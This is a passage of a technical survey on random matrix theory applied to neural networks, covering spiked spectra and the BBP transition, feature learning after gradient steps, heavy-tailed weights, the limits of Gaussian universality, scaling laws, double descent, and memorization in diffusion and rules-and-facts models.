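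They fitted the formula to the five largest eigenvalues at many batch sizes throughout training. The fit was excellent for all three networks at initialization. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, it weakened during training but was good again at the end. For VGG-16, it broke down almost completely by the last epoch. For a small fully connected network on MNIST, it was already poor after one epoch.

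## What training does to the spectrum

The formulas for double descent come from models whose hidden weights are not trained. In the proportional limit, one such model, the random-features model, can learn only the linear part of its target. Training the hidden weights can remove this restriction. In the simplest cases, training adds a low-rank matrix to the random weights, which leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged and produces a few outlier eigenvalues whose eigenvectors encode what the network has learned.

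### When an outlier appears

Suppose p inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, u, where the variance is 1 + θ. The true covariance matrix is then Σ = I + θuuᵀ. The direction u can add an eigenvalue outside the bulk of the sample covariance matrix's spectrum.

The deterministic equivalent locates this eigenvalue. The quantity uᵀQ(z)u becomes infinite when z reaches an eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with u, and its equivalent is 1/[(1 + θ)/(1 + γm) − z], where γ = p/n and m is the Marchenko–Pastur transform at z. The denominator vanishes at z = (1 + θ)/(1 + γm). Combining this with the Marchenko–Pastur equation, 1/m = 1/(1 + γm) − z, gives m = −1/(θ + γ), and hence

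z = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

To the right of the bulk, m rises from −1/(√γ + γ) at the edge towards zero, so it reaches −1/(θ + γ) only if θ > √γ. If θ is smaller, there is no outlier, and the largest eigenvalue stays at the bulk edge, (1 + √γ)². This change at θ = √γ is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who established it in 2005.

With γ = 0.25, the threshold is θ = 0.5 and the bulk ends at 2.25. A spike of θ = 1 produces an outlier at 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The squared cosine of the angle between its eigenvector and u is (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ) = 0.6.

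| θ | True eigenvalue | Largest sample eigenvalue | Squared cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 (bulk edge) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 (bulk edge) | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.38 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.31 | 0.93 |

The same rule applies to a noise matrix plus a rank-one matrix with singular value √θ (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024, *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*). Weights have this form after a little training.

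### One gradient step

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-layer network after a single gradient step of size α on the first layer. The network has N hidden units, Gaussian inputs and random initial weights, scaled so that its output starts close to zero. After the step, ridge regression fits the output weights on fresh samples, which keeps the regression data independent of the trained weights.

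The first gradient is almost a rank-one matrix. Since the output is near zero, the residuals are close to the labels y. The slope f′ splits into its average, μ₁, and a remainder that nearly averages out over the samples. Unit a, with output weight cₐ, therefore moves by about

αμ₁cₐβ̂, where β̂ = Xᵀy/n.

All the units move along the same direction β̂, which is a noisy estimate of the linear part of the target. If that linear part has coefficients of length b, the strength of the spike in the weight matrix is

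θ = α²μ₁²[b² + (d/n)E(y²)],

and the outlier rule holds with γ = N/d. (The formula that Ba and colleagues print leaves label noise out of E(y²), where it belongs. Wang and colleagues include it.)

For example, if the network has tanh units with N = d and n = 4d, and a linear function explains 0.75 of the labels' variance of 1, then θ = 0.367α² and an outlier appears once α exceeds 1.65. At α = 3, the largest squared singular value of the weights is about 5.6, above the bulk edge of 4, and the squared cosine between its singular vector and the true direction is 0.52.

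If α stays fixed as the network grows, this improves the features, but only up to a point. Ba and colleagues prove that if the target is a function of a single projection β·x and has a linear part, one step lowers the test error of the ridge fit for any ratio of samples to inputs. For odd activations, however, Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of such steps, because each weight changes by much less than its initial size. The network therefore can't do better than the best linear model on the raw inputs.

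With a step size of order √N, the changes to the weights are as large as the initial weights. Ba and colleagues prove that, for certain target functions, the same procedure then beats both the best linear model and a broad class of kernel methods.

### How Gaussian equivalence fails

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, worked out what happens between these two extremes, with α proportional to nᶜ for an exponent c between 0 and 1/2. After the step, unit a applies f to its old input plus a shift of αμ₁cₐ(x·β̂). Expanding f in powers of the shift produces a series of rank-one matrices, one for each power k:

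F ≈ F₀ + Σₖ hₖ(αμ₁)ᵏ (Xβ̂)ᵏ(cᵏ)ᵀ.

Here F₀ is the untrained feature matrix, X holds the fresh samples, hₖ is the k-th Hermite coefficient of f, c in the last factor is the vector of output weights, and vector powers apply entry by entry.

A term matters only if it stands out from the bulk of F₀, which has size √n. The vector (Xβ̂)ᵏ has length of order √n. The output weights are of size 1/√N, so the vector of their k-th powers has length of order N^((1−k)/2). With N proportional to n, the k-th term has size n^(1 + kc − k/2), so it stands out if c > (k − 1)/(2k).

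| Exponent c | Number of spikes | Highest power of x·β̂ | Range of nᶜ at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 5.6 |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 5.6 to 10 |
| 1/3 to 3/8 | 3 | 3 | 10 to 13.3 |

Once the second spike appears, the features contain (x·β̂)², a nonlinear function of the input that no mixture of linear features and independent noise can reproduce. Gaussian equivalence then fails for F as a whole. Moniri and colleagues prove a replacement, in which F₀ plus the spikes gives the same limiting training and test errors as F. Gaussian equivalence still applies to F₀, so they can calculate the errors with the usual resolvent methods. (Their test-error theorem assumes that both errors converge.)

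With one spike, the improvement in test error over random features depends on the linear part of the target. A second spike adds an improvement proportional to b⁴ times the squared strength of the quadratic part. This second improvement vanishes when b = 0, because β̂ then carries no information about the true direction. The limiting error is constant within each range of c and drops at the boundaries.

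They checked this with n = 1,000, N = 500, d = 300 and a centred ReLU, comparing two targets with the same total label variance: one linear with noise, the other with a quadratic term in place of the noise. As predicted, the errors for the two targets fell together up to about c = 1/4 and separated beyond it. At this size, though, the whole two-spike range covers less than a factor of two in step size, so the jumps are blurred and constant factors matter as much as the exponent.

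Wang and colleagues proved a conjecture of Ba and colleagues about fixed step sizes, showing that the features of new test inputs also develop an outlier. The outlier appears where the Gaussian equivalent predicts, and its eigenvector aligns with the test labels.

They also tracked outliers through deep networks with random weights, where the signal comes from the data instead of from training. Suppose the inputs form two clusters, with a spike of θ = 4 and n = d. The top eigenvector of the inputs' Gram matrix has a squared cosine of 0.75 with the cluster labels. According to their formulas, a random tanh layer of width n reduces this to 0.49, while a layer of width 10n reduces it to 0.72. Each further layer weakens the signal, and a weak spike eventually disappears into the bulk. In their experiments, 50 steps of gradient descent could make the alignment grow with depth instead.

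### Directions that the first steps miss

One gradient step learns about the target only through Xᵀy. If the label is y = (β·x)², the inputs x and −x have the same label, so Xᵀy averages to zero and the step gives no information about β. Montanari and Wang (2026) call such directions hard in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. They study networks with a fixed number of hidden units as n and d grow with n/d fixed, and train the first layer by gradient descent on the same samples at every step. They prove that gradient descent cannot learn a hard direction in any fixed number of steps.

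What happens next depends on the Hessian at the point that training has reached. For a network with one unit it has the form

(1/n) Σ gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

a covariance matrix in which each sample has its own weight gᵢ. These weights depend on the labels, so they can be systematically lower for samples with a large (β·x)². When n/d is above a critical value, this pushes one negative eigenvalue out below the bulk, with an eigenvector that overlaps with β. The loss then curves downwards in a useful direction. The network's initial overlap with β is only about 1/√d, but it should grow exponentially along this eigenvector, so learning takes a time of order log d.

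For y = (β·x)² and a single GeLU unit (a smooth relative of the ReLU), the predicted critical value is n/d ≈ 6.0, and simulations with d from 1,000 to 4,000 matched it. The best spectral method, which computes an eigenvector of a covariance matrix with optimally chosen sample weights, needs only n/d > 0.5. Gradient descent needs about twelve times as much data because the sample weights gᵢ it produces are worse. Starting the network from the spectral solution reduces the data gradient descent needs by a factor of about five.

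The same picture explains a form of grokking, in which test error drops long after the network has fitted its training data. In a run with d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed near its initial value, and the unit turned towards β only later. The delay should grow as n/d approaches the critical value, because the negative eigenvalue moves closer to the bulk.

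The Hessian result is a theorem that covers the dependence between the weights and the reused data, which earlier analyses avoided by assuming fresh samples. The link from the negative eigenvalue to successful training rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

### Outliers that disappear again

Longer training can also hide a signal. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) analyzes a linear model that learns a d × d matrix A by gradient flow. The true matrix is θvvᵀ, where v is a unit vector, and the outputs are noisy. Half of the input directions have a covariance eigenvalue of 1 and half have 0.01, so the model learns the first half 100 times faster.

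They calculate the eigenvalues of A + Aᵀ at every training time. At first the random initial weights dominate the spectrum. As the model learns the fast directions, the initial noise in those directions fades and an outlier aligned with v separates from the bulk. Later the model fits noise in the slow directions, where the noise ends up ten times as large as in the fast ones. The bulk widens, and for intermediate θ it absorbs the outlier.

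A weak signal never produces an outlier, and a strong one produces an outlier that persists. A signal of intermediate strength produces an outlier only during a window of time, and the outlier's eigenvector is closest to v at some point inside that window. Numerical calculations support the conjecture that these are the only three cases. With as many samples as inputs, no stopping time reveals the signal unless θ exceeds 1.69. With one sample per hundred inputs, θ has to exceed about 41.

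Coeurdoux and colleagues also trained nonlinear models on the same data. In a two-layer tanh network, an outlier aligned with v appeared and disappeared in both layers together. In a small attention model, which combines information from different parts of its input, only one of the three weight matrices behaved this way. Another had outliers orthogonal to v, so an outlier alone is not evidence that a model has learned the right thing.

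### Heavy tails in trained weights

The weight spectra of large trained networks are often messier than a bulk with a few spikes. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney reported that these spectra tend to have heavy tails, where the density of large eigenvalues falls like a power law. They interpret this as self-regularization, meaning that training itself limits the network's complexity. Their open-source tool, WeightWatcher, fits the power law's exponent and uses it to score each layer without training or test data.

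*SETOL* (2025), by Martin and Christopher Hinrichs, tries to derive these scores from statistical mechanics. It treats one layer's trained weight matrix as a teacher and considers all the student matrices that could reproduce its outputs. A high-temperature approximation turns the average agreement between student and teacher into a sum of R-transforms, which do for sums of free matrices what S-transforms do for products. According to *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026), the quality of the whole network is then approximately the product of the layers' qualities, each of which depends only on that layer's measured spectrum.

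Multiplying a trained weight matrix by random rotations on both sides would ruin the network, but it would not change the singular values and so would not change the score. The score can therefore be meaningful only for matrices that training has produced. The theory also takes the spectrum as an input, so it does not explain why training would create a heavy tail.

Others dispute that the tails are heavy. In 2022 Thamm, Staats and Rosenow tested the power-law hypothesis statistically and rejected it for several small image-recognition networks. In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) report that in Thamm and colleagues' other tests, singular vectors from the bulk looked random and the deviations came mainly from the largest singular values. These results favour a random bulk with informative outliers,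 at least for networks of that size.

### Separating signal from noise

If the bulk is noise, we should be able to delete it. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, compared two ways of fitting the Marchenko–Pastur law to a weight matrix, which give slightly different cutoffs between noise and signal. They trained a three-layer network, a version of LeNet and a version of AlexNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10. (LeNet and AlexNet are standard convolutional networks.)

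Some layers had few singular values above the cutoffs, such as 11 of 4,096 in one layer of AlexNet on MNIST. Others had many more, such as 226 or 260 of 1,024, depending on the method, in the first layer of the three-layer network on CIFAR-10. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, deleting all singular values below the cutoff in every layer left an accuracy of 76.3 percent with either method. Choosing the better method for each layer left an accuracy of 76.4 percent and removed 69.2 percent of the parameters.

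The score for a cutoff uses the BBP formulas to estimate how well the retained singular vectors match the true signal. Its correlation with test accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.93 as the number of singular values kept in one layer varied. These correlations compare truncated versions of the same network, so they don't show that the score can rank different networks or that the deleted part was noise.

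One of their own results suggests that it was not. In the three-layer network on MNIST, removing the singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur range cut accuracy from 98.3 to 94.2 percent, more than tripling the error rate. A bulk that fits the law can still contain information, because the law constrains only the singular values. Nishikawa and colleagues also cite *Small singular values matter*, a 2025 paper on transformers by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow.

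### Overfitting after grokking

Prakash and Martin propose using the bulk differently, to test for overfitting from the weights alone. They shuffle the entries of each weight matrix, fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to the result, and count the eigenvalues beyond the edge, which they call correlation traps. Shuffling keeps the weight values but destroys their arrangement, so it removes learned structure such as the spike from a gradient step. Any outlier that remains must come from the values themselves, such as a few very large weights.

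They trained three models far beyond grokking: a small network on 1,000 MNIST images, a one-layer transformer on modular addition, and an eight-layer transformer on made-up facts that it had to combine. In all three, test accuracy eventually fell while training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. For modular addition, it fell from an average of 97 percent to 68 percent. The weight matrices had essentially no traps before or during grokking, and an average of about five each during the decline. In the MNIST network, a small weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the loss of accuracy.

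Interventions give stronger evidence than the timing does. A late checkpoint of the MNIST network had 50.3 percent test accuracy. Further training from that checkpoint raised accuracy to 64.5 percent with the traps removed, 58.9 percent with the largest weights removed instead, and 50.8 percent with nothing removed. Zeroing the largest weights, one for each trap, also cut the number of shuffled outliers from 38 to 23, so unusually large weights seem to be part of the explanation.

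Traps are not always harmful. When Prakash and Martin removed them one at a time, some removals lowered the test error, some raised it and some had no effect. Their theory of ridgeless regression with one covariance spike gives a similar result. With γ = 4 and a coefficient vector of length 1 along the spike, the bias is 0.75 without a spike, 0.94 for θ = 4 and 0.44 for θ = 20. Both spikes are well above the detection threshold of 2, but the smaller one raises the bias and the larger one lowers it. As a share of the label variance, which grows with θ, the bias falls in both cases.

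The three models were small, and the experiments deliberately trained them for far too long. The results show that traps accompany one kind of overfitting, but not how often traps occur in networks that generalize well. Prakash and Martin also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but left open whether those traps affect the models' predictions.

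## How the formulas fare on real data and practical networks

The exact learning curves assume that inputs behave like Gaussian vectors, that the number of samples grows in proportion to the dimension, and that the loss is squared error. They also predict a peak in test error that people who train large networks seldom report. Researchers have tested these assumptions and the predicted peak on real data, and the formulas are much more accurate in some tests than in others.

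### Learning curves of real images

Ridge regression's average error depends on the inputs only through covariance matrices and the correlation between features and labels, so universality might extend the formulas even to images, which are far from Gaussian. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They measured the covariance and correlations on all 70,000 images in each dataset, put them into the Gaussian formulas, then ran ridge regression on smaller samples.

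The predicted curve matched the measured one, including the peak, when the task was to tell even digits from odd ones with 1,953 features. It also matched for features taken from a network with 2,352 hidden units at several stages of its training on Fashion-MNIST. After 200 epochs, the covariance of those features had rank 380, which should move the peak without a penalty from about 2,352 samples to about 380. The predictions drifted from the measurements only when the sample approached the size of the whole data set.

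Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, used generalized cross-validation (GCV) to estimate test error for linearized versions of larger networks from the training data alone. They ran ridge regression on five image data sets with linearized residual networks of 18 to 101 layers, then compared the estimates with the true test error. Over 90 percent of the estimates were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms, across many sample sizes and penalties. The estimates were least accurate for small samples with small penalties.

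These linear models are less accurate than fully trained networks, but not drastically. On CIFAR-100, a pretrained ResNet-34 misclassified 15.9 percent of test images after all its weights were fine-tuned, while the linearized version fitted by Wei and colleagues misclassified 19.0 percent.

Simpler predictors did much worse than GCV, for which the correlation between predicted and actual error was at least 0.979 on every data set. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.98 for a formula that uses only the spectrum and assumes that the true coefficients point in a random direction. The length of the fitted coefficient vector, divided by √n, was negatively correlated with the error on every data set, because the vector kept growing as more data improved the predictions. This doesn't contradict Belkin and colleagues' explanation of the second descent, which compares models of different widths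 on the same data.

GCV requires training the model first. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, predict the curve without even constructing the kernel matrix. Many kernels depend on two inputs mainly through their product x · x′, and can be written as

K(x, x′) = Σ c_ℓ (x · x′)^ℓ / ℓ!.

If the data are Gaussian and the kernel is wide compared with their spread, the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials in the principal components of the data. The eigenvalue of a product of total degree ℓ is c_ℓ times the product of the variances of its components, with each variance raised to the degree of the polynomial in that component. For example, the degree-2 polynomial in a component with variance 0.3 has eigenvalue 0.3²c₂ = 0.09c₂.

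The effective-ridge formula gives the test error from these eigenvalues and a polynomial decomposition of the target. In the paper's plots, the predictions followed the measured curves, including the constant factors, on CIFAR-5m (a much larger set of CIFAR-like images), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. The method fails if the kernel is too narrow. For kernels with a kink, such as the ReLU's, it also needs data of high effective dimension. Its accuracy fell as the data got simpler, from CIFAR to SVHN to MNIST to tables of numbers, because the principal components of simple data look less Gaussian.

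### Where the Gaussian predictions fail

The test squared error is an average of squares, so it depends only on second moments. The fraction of misclassified inputs depends on the whole distribution of the model's scores, so non-Gaussian data can change it substantially.

Two features can have the same mean and variance in each class but different classification error rates. An example is z = √2·y + e, where the label y is 1 or −1 and the noise e has mean 0 and variance 1. If e is Gaussian, the sign of z gives the wrong label 7.9 percent of the time. If e is 1 or −1 with equal probability, z is 2.41 or 0.41 when y = 1 and −0.41 or −2.41 when y = −1, so its sign is always right.

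Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, studied inputs that are linear combinations of independent factors, a few of which carry information about the label. They proved that the Gaussian predictions of training and test accuracy hold exactly when the informative factors are Gaussian within each class. The other factors can have almost any distribution, because the classifier's score adds up many small contributions from them and the sum is close to Gaussian. A trained classifier puts large weights on the informative factors, so their distributions affect the shape of the score's distribution.

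The choice of loss matters too. Mai and Liao show that training with a squared loss produces statistically the same classifier whether or not the informative factors are Gaussian, so it can't exploit the shape of their distribution, but logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, can. With 800 samples, 200 dimensions and a factor with two equally likely values, logistic loss beat squared loss even when squared loss had its best ridge penalty. It had no advantage on the matching Gaussian data.

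Loureiro and colleagues saw the same limits on real images. For the Fashion-MNIST features, their theory predicted the squared error but not the classification error. It also failed for logistic regression that separated animals from other objects in grey-scale CIFAR-10 images. It did work for logistic regression on artificial images that a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 had generated from Gaussian noise, so success on realistic-looking images does not guarantee success on real ones.

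### When samples outnumber dimensions

The eigenvalues that Karkada and colleagues use explain why a random-features model learns only the linear part of its target in the proportional limit, and what changes with more data. For the kernel e^(x·x′), where every c_ℓ is 1, and inputs with 100 independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 0.01, there are 100 linear eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 10⁻², 5,050 quadratic ones with 10⁻⁴, and 171,700 cubic ones with 10⁻⁶. The table gives solutions to the effective-ridge equation for this kernel without a penalty. Its middle columns give the fraction of each component that the fit recovers.

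| Samples n | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Excess error from label noise, σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.19 |
| 7,500 | 99% | 65% | 2% | 0.44 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 96% | 19% | 0.28 |
| 260,000 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0.57 |

The kernel learns one degree at a time, and the error from noise has a bump shortly after n passes the number of functions of each degree. At each bump, the data are just about enough to determine a group of coefficients with equal eigenvalues. Functions of higher degree act as a ridge penalty and keep the bumps low. If the kernel stopped at degree 2, the error at n = 5,151 would be infinite. In 2022, Xiao and co-authors analyzed such curves with several peaks for n proportional to a power of d.

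Real data blur these steps because their components have very different variances. If the largest variance is 0.3 and the smallest is 0.001, the kernel above learns the square of the first component long before it learns the last component. Networks with all their weights trained showed the same ordering. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on single Hermite polynomials of CIFAR-5m images and found that the training time grew like one over the square root of the eigenvalue. In a linear model it grows like one over the eigenvalue, so trained networks learn functions with small eigenvalues relatively faster.

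### Power laws

In many real data sets the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power of their rank. Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is k^(−A) and the squared coefficient of the target along the k-th eigenvector is k^(−B). For ridgeless regression with noiseless labels, the effective ridge κ solves

Σₖ sₖ/(sₖ + κ) = n.

Each eigenvalue well above κ contributes about 1 to the sum, and there are about κ^(−1/A) of these, so κ is proportional to n^(−A). The fit therefore learns roughly the first n components. What it misses is the sum of k^(−A−B) over k > n, which is proportional to

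n^(−(A+B−1)).

The partly learned components before the nth add an error of the same order if B < A + 1. The factor 1/(1 − g) in the error formula tends to A, so it doesn't change the exponent. Without a penalty, label noise adds an error of σ²(A − 1) that doesn't vanish as n grows.

To test this, Wei and colleagues had to estimate A and B. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix converge slowly to the true ones, so they give a poor estimate of A. Wei and colleagues instead estimated A from the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹, which grows like n^A, and B from a similar quantity that involves the labels. The table compares the predicted exponent, A + B − 1, with the one they measured for ridge regression with the best penalty.

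| Data and linearized network | A | B | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untrained ResNet-18 | 1.535 | −0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 1.270 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, untrained ResNet-34 | 1.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 1.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

(For the Food-101 images, the paper prints a measured exponent of 0.985 in one table and 0.099 in another. The second must be right, since the prediction is 0.087.)

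Pretraining makes the eigenvalues fall more slowly, which by itself would raise the error. It still lowers the error overall because the labels line up much better with the leading eigenvectors. Small inaccuracies in the predicted exponent become large when extrapolating. For the pretrained CIFAR-10 features, halving the error takes about 46 times as much data under the predicted exponent and 72 times under the measured one.

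Atanasov and colleagues connect these results to the scaling laws of large language models, whose error falls as a power of model size and of the amount of data. In an influential 2020 fit by Kaplan and co-authors, both exponents were below 0.1, so halving the error would take more than 1,000 times as many parameters or as much text. In linear models, the smaller of N and n limits the error, which falls as a power of that quantity with an exponent that depends on the data. Increasing the larger one only brings the error closer to a plateau, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N or 1/n.

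The random-features formula shows the second kind of scaling, since its width term U·n/(N − n) is about U·n/N for wide networks. This term can matter well past the threshold. In the noiseless ReLU example with n = 3d, finite width still causes more than half of the error in a network with five times as many features as samples. The theory explains how such power laws can arise, but getting the exponents requires measuring the spectrum, and a language model's features, unlike random features, change during training.

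### Double descent in practical networks

The best-known evidence for double descent in modern networks comes from experiments that Nakkiran and co-authors published in 2019. In a central experiment, described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs with 15 percent of the training labels deliberately made wrong. Double descent appeared as they increased either model size or training time. According to *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), which summarizes this work, the peak occurred at the interpolation threshold. More training data could therefore increase a medium-sized network's test error by moving the network closer to the peak.

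According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), double descent was most prominent with added label noise, and early stopping weakened it. The linear formulas predict both results. They also suggest that adding label noise exaggerates the effect practitioners would see, since fewer than 1 percent of the original CIFAR-10 labels are wrong.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent is an edge case with little practical relevance. It generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers scale. They attribute its absence partly to regularization, whether explicit or from early stopping and stochastic gradient descent. They also argue, as in earlier work with Alicia Curth, that the curve depends on measuring a model's size by its parameter count, which may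 be a poor measure of complexity.

The formulas can also be used to test a different measure of model size, such as sensitivity to label noise, defined as n times the variance that noise of variance 1 adds to the predictions. For least squares with p much smaller than n, this is about p. For ridgeless regression with uncorrelated inputs, it is nγ/(1 − γ) below the threshold and n/(γ − 1) above it, so past the threshold the effective size falls as parameters are added. When error is plotted against effective size, the second descent is a move back towards smaller models, and the peak is at the far right, where a classical statistician would expect it.

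This removes much of the paradox, but the two branches still do not coincide. In the ReLU example with n = 3d, networks with N = 0.5n and N = 2.5n features have nearly the same effective size, but their errors on noiseless labels are 0.62 and 0.12, respectively. The wider network is better because its features can express the target more accurately. Anyone who chooses a width for an unregularized network will still encounter the peak, whichever quantity is on the horizontal axis.

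*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows double descent in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, as evidence that the effect is not specific to neural networks. It treats the second descent as real and attributes it to compressibility, because larger models past the threshold fit the training data about equally well but can have simpler descriptions.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images, are an exception to the rule that bigger models overfit harmlessly. They learn to predict the noise added to a training image, a regression problem with a squared loss. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* trains networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 grey-scale photographs of faces, with m fixed noise patterns for each photograph. It also solves a random-features model in the proportional limit.

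The test error peaks near p = nm instead of p = n, where p is the number of features in the solvable model, n is the number of images and m is the number of noise patterns per image. With 1,000 images and 100 noise patterns each, the peak would be at about 100,000 features. The error starts to rise much earlier, near p = n, and after the peak it levels off above its first minimum.

This happens because, with many noise patterns per image, the function that best fits the training data moves every noisy picture towards the nearest training image. A large model approaches this function smoothly and accurately, so it memorizes the training set. Its variance falls after the peak, as in ordinary regression, but its bias keeps growing. In practice each image gets about 2,000 noise patterns, which puts the peak so far out that real models are on the rising part of the curve. Size still helps when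 something prevents memorization. Large networks with early stopping outperform unregularized networks of every size, and a ridge penalty has the same effect in the solvable model.

### Learning rules and memorizing facts

Memorization is sometimes the goal. A language model should learn the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also store that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, model this with labels of 1 or −1. Most labels are the sign of w · x, where x is the input and w is an unknown vector, and a fraction q are random facts. During training, the facts are indistinguishable from label noise, but the model has to reproduce them afterwards while also applying the rule to new inputs.

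A linear model cannot do both well. A very wide random-features model can, because its linear part learns the rule and the nonlinear part of its features stores the facts. With a squared loss, the ridge penalty that gives the lowest error on the rule is zero if

μ⋆²/μ₁² ≥ π/(2(1 − q)²) − 1,

and positive otherwise. This is Mei and Montanari's condition for the best penalty to be zero, since the right-hand side is the ratio of the labels' nonlinear and random variance to their linear variance. When the two sides are equal, the model memorizes every fact and also reaches the lowest error on the rule that any of these kernels can achieve with a squared loss.

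For q = 0.1 the right-hand side is 0.94, while the ReLU's ratio is only 0.36, so a ReLU model has to give up some accuracy on the rule to store all the facts. This loss in accuracy is modest and shrinks with more data. As n/d grows, the error on the rule falls like √(d/n) with or without a penalty, whereas the best possible method for learning the rule alone would improve much faster, like d/n. After tuning, the hinge loss used in support vector machines gave slightly lower errors than the squared loss, but with the hinge loss no kernel achieved its lowest error on the rule while also storing every fact.

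Farné and colleagues built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, in which the rule was to tell cats from dogs and the facts were random labels on car images. Kernel ridge regression, with 3,072 input dimensions and four times as many samples, reproduced the trade-off between learning the rule and memorising the facts, but only qualitatively. In the theory, many kernels reach the same lowest error on the rule once the penalty is tuned, whereas on the images the error depended on the kernel's width. Deeper networks that learned their own features eased the trade-off substantially, predicting new cats and dogs better than the fixed kernels did while recalling the facts.
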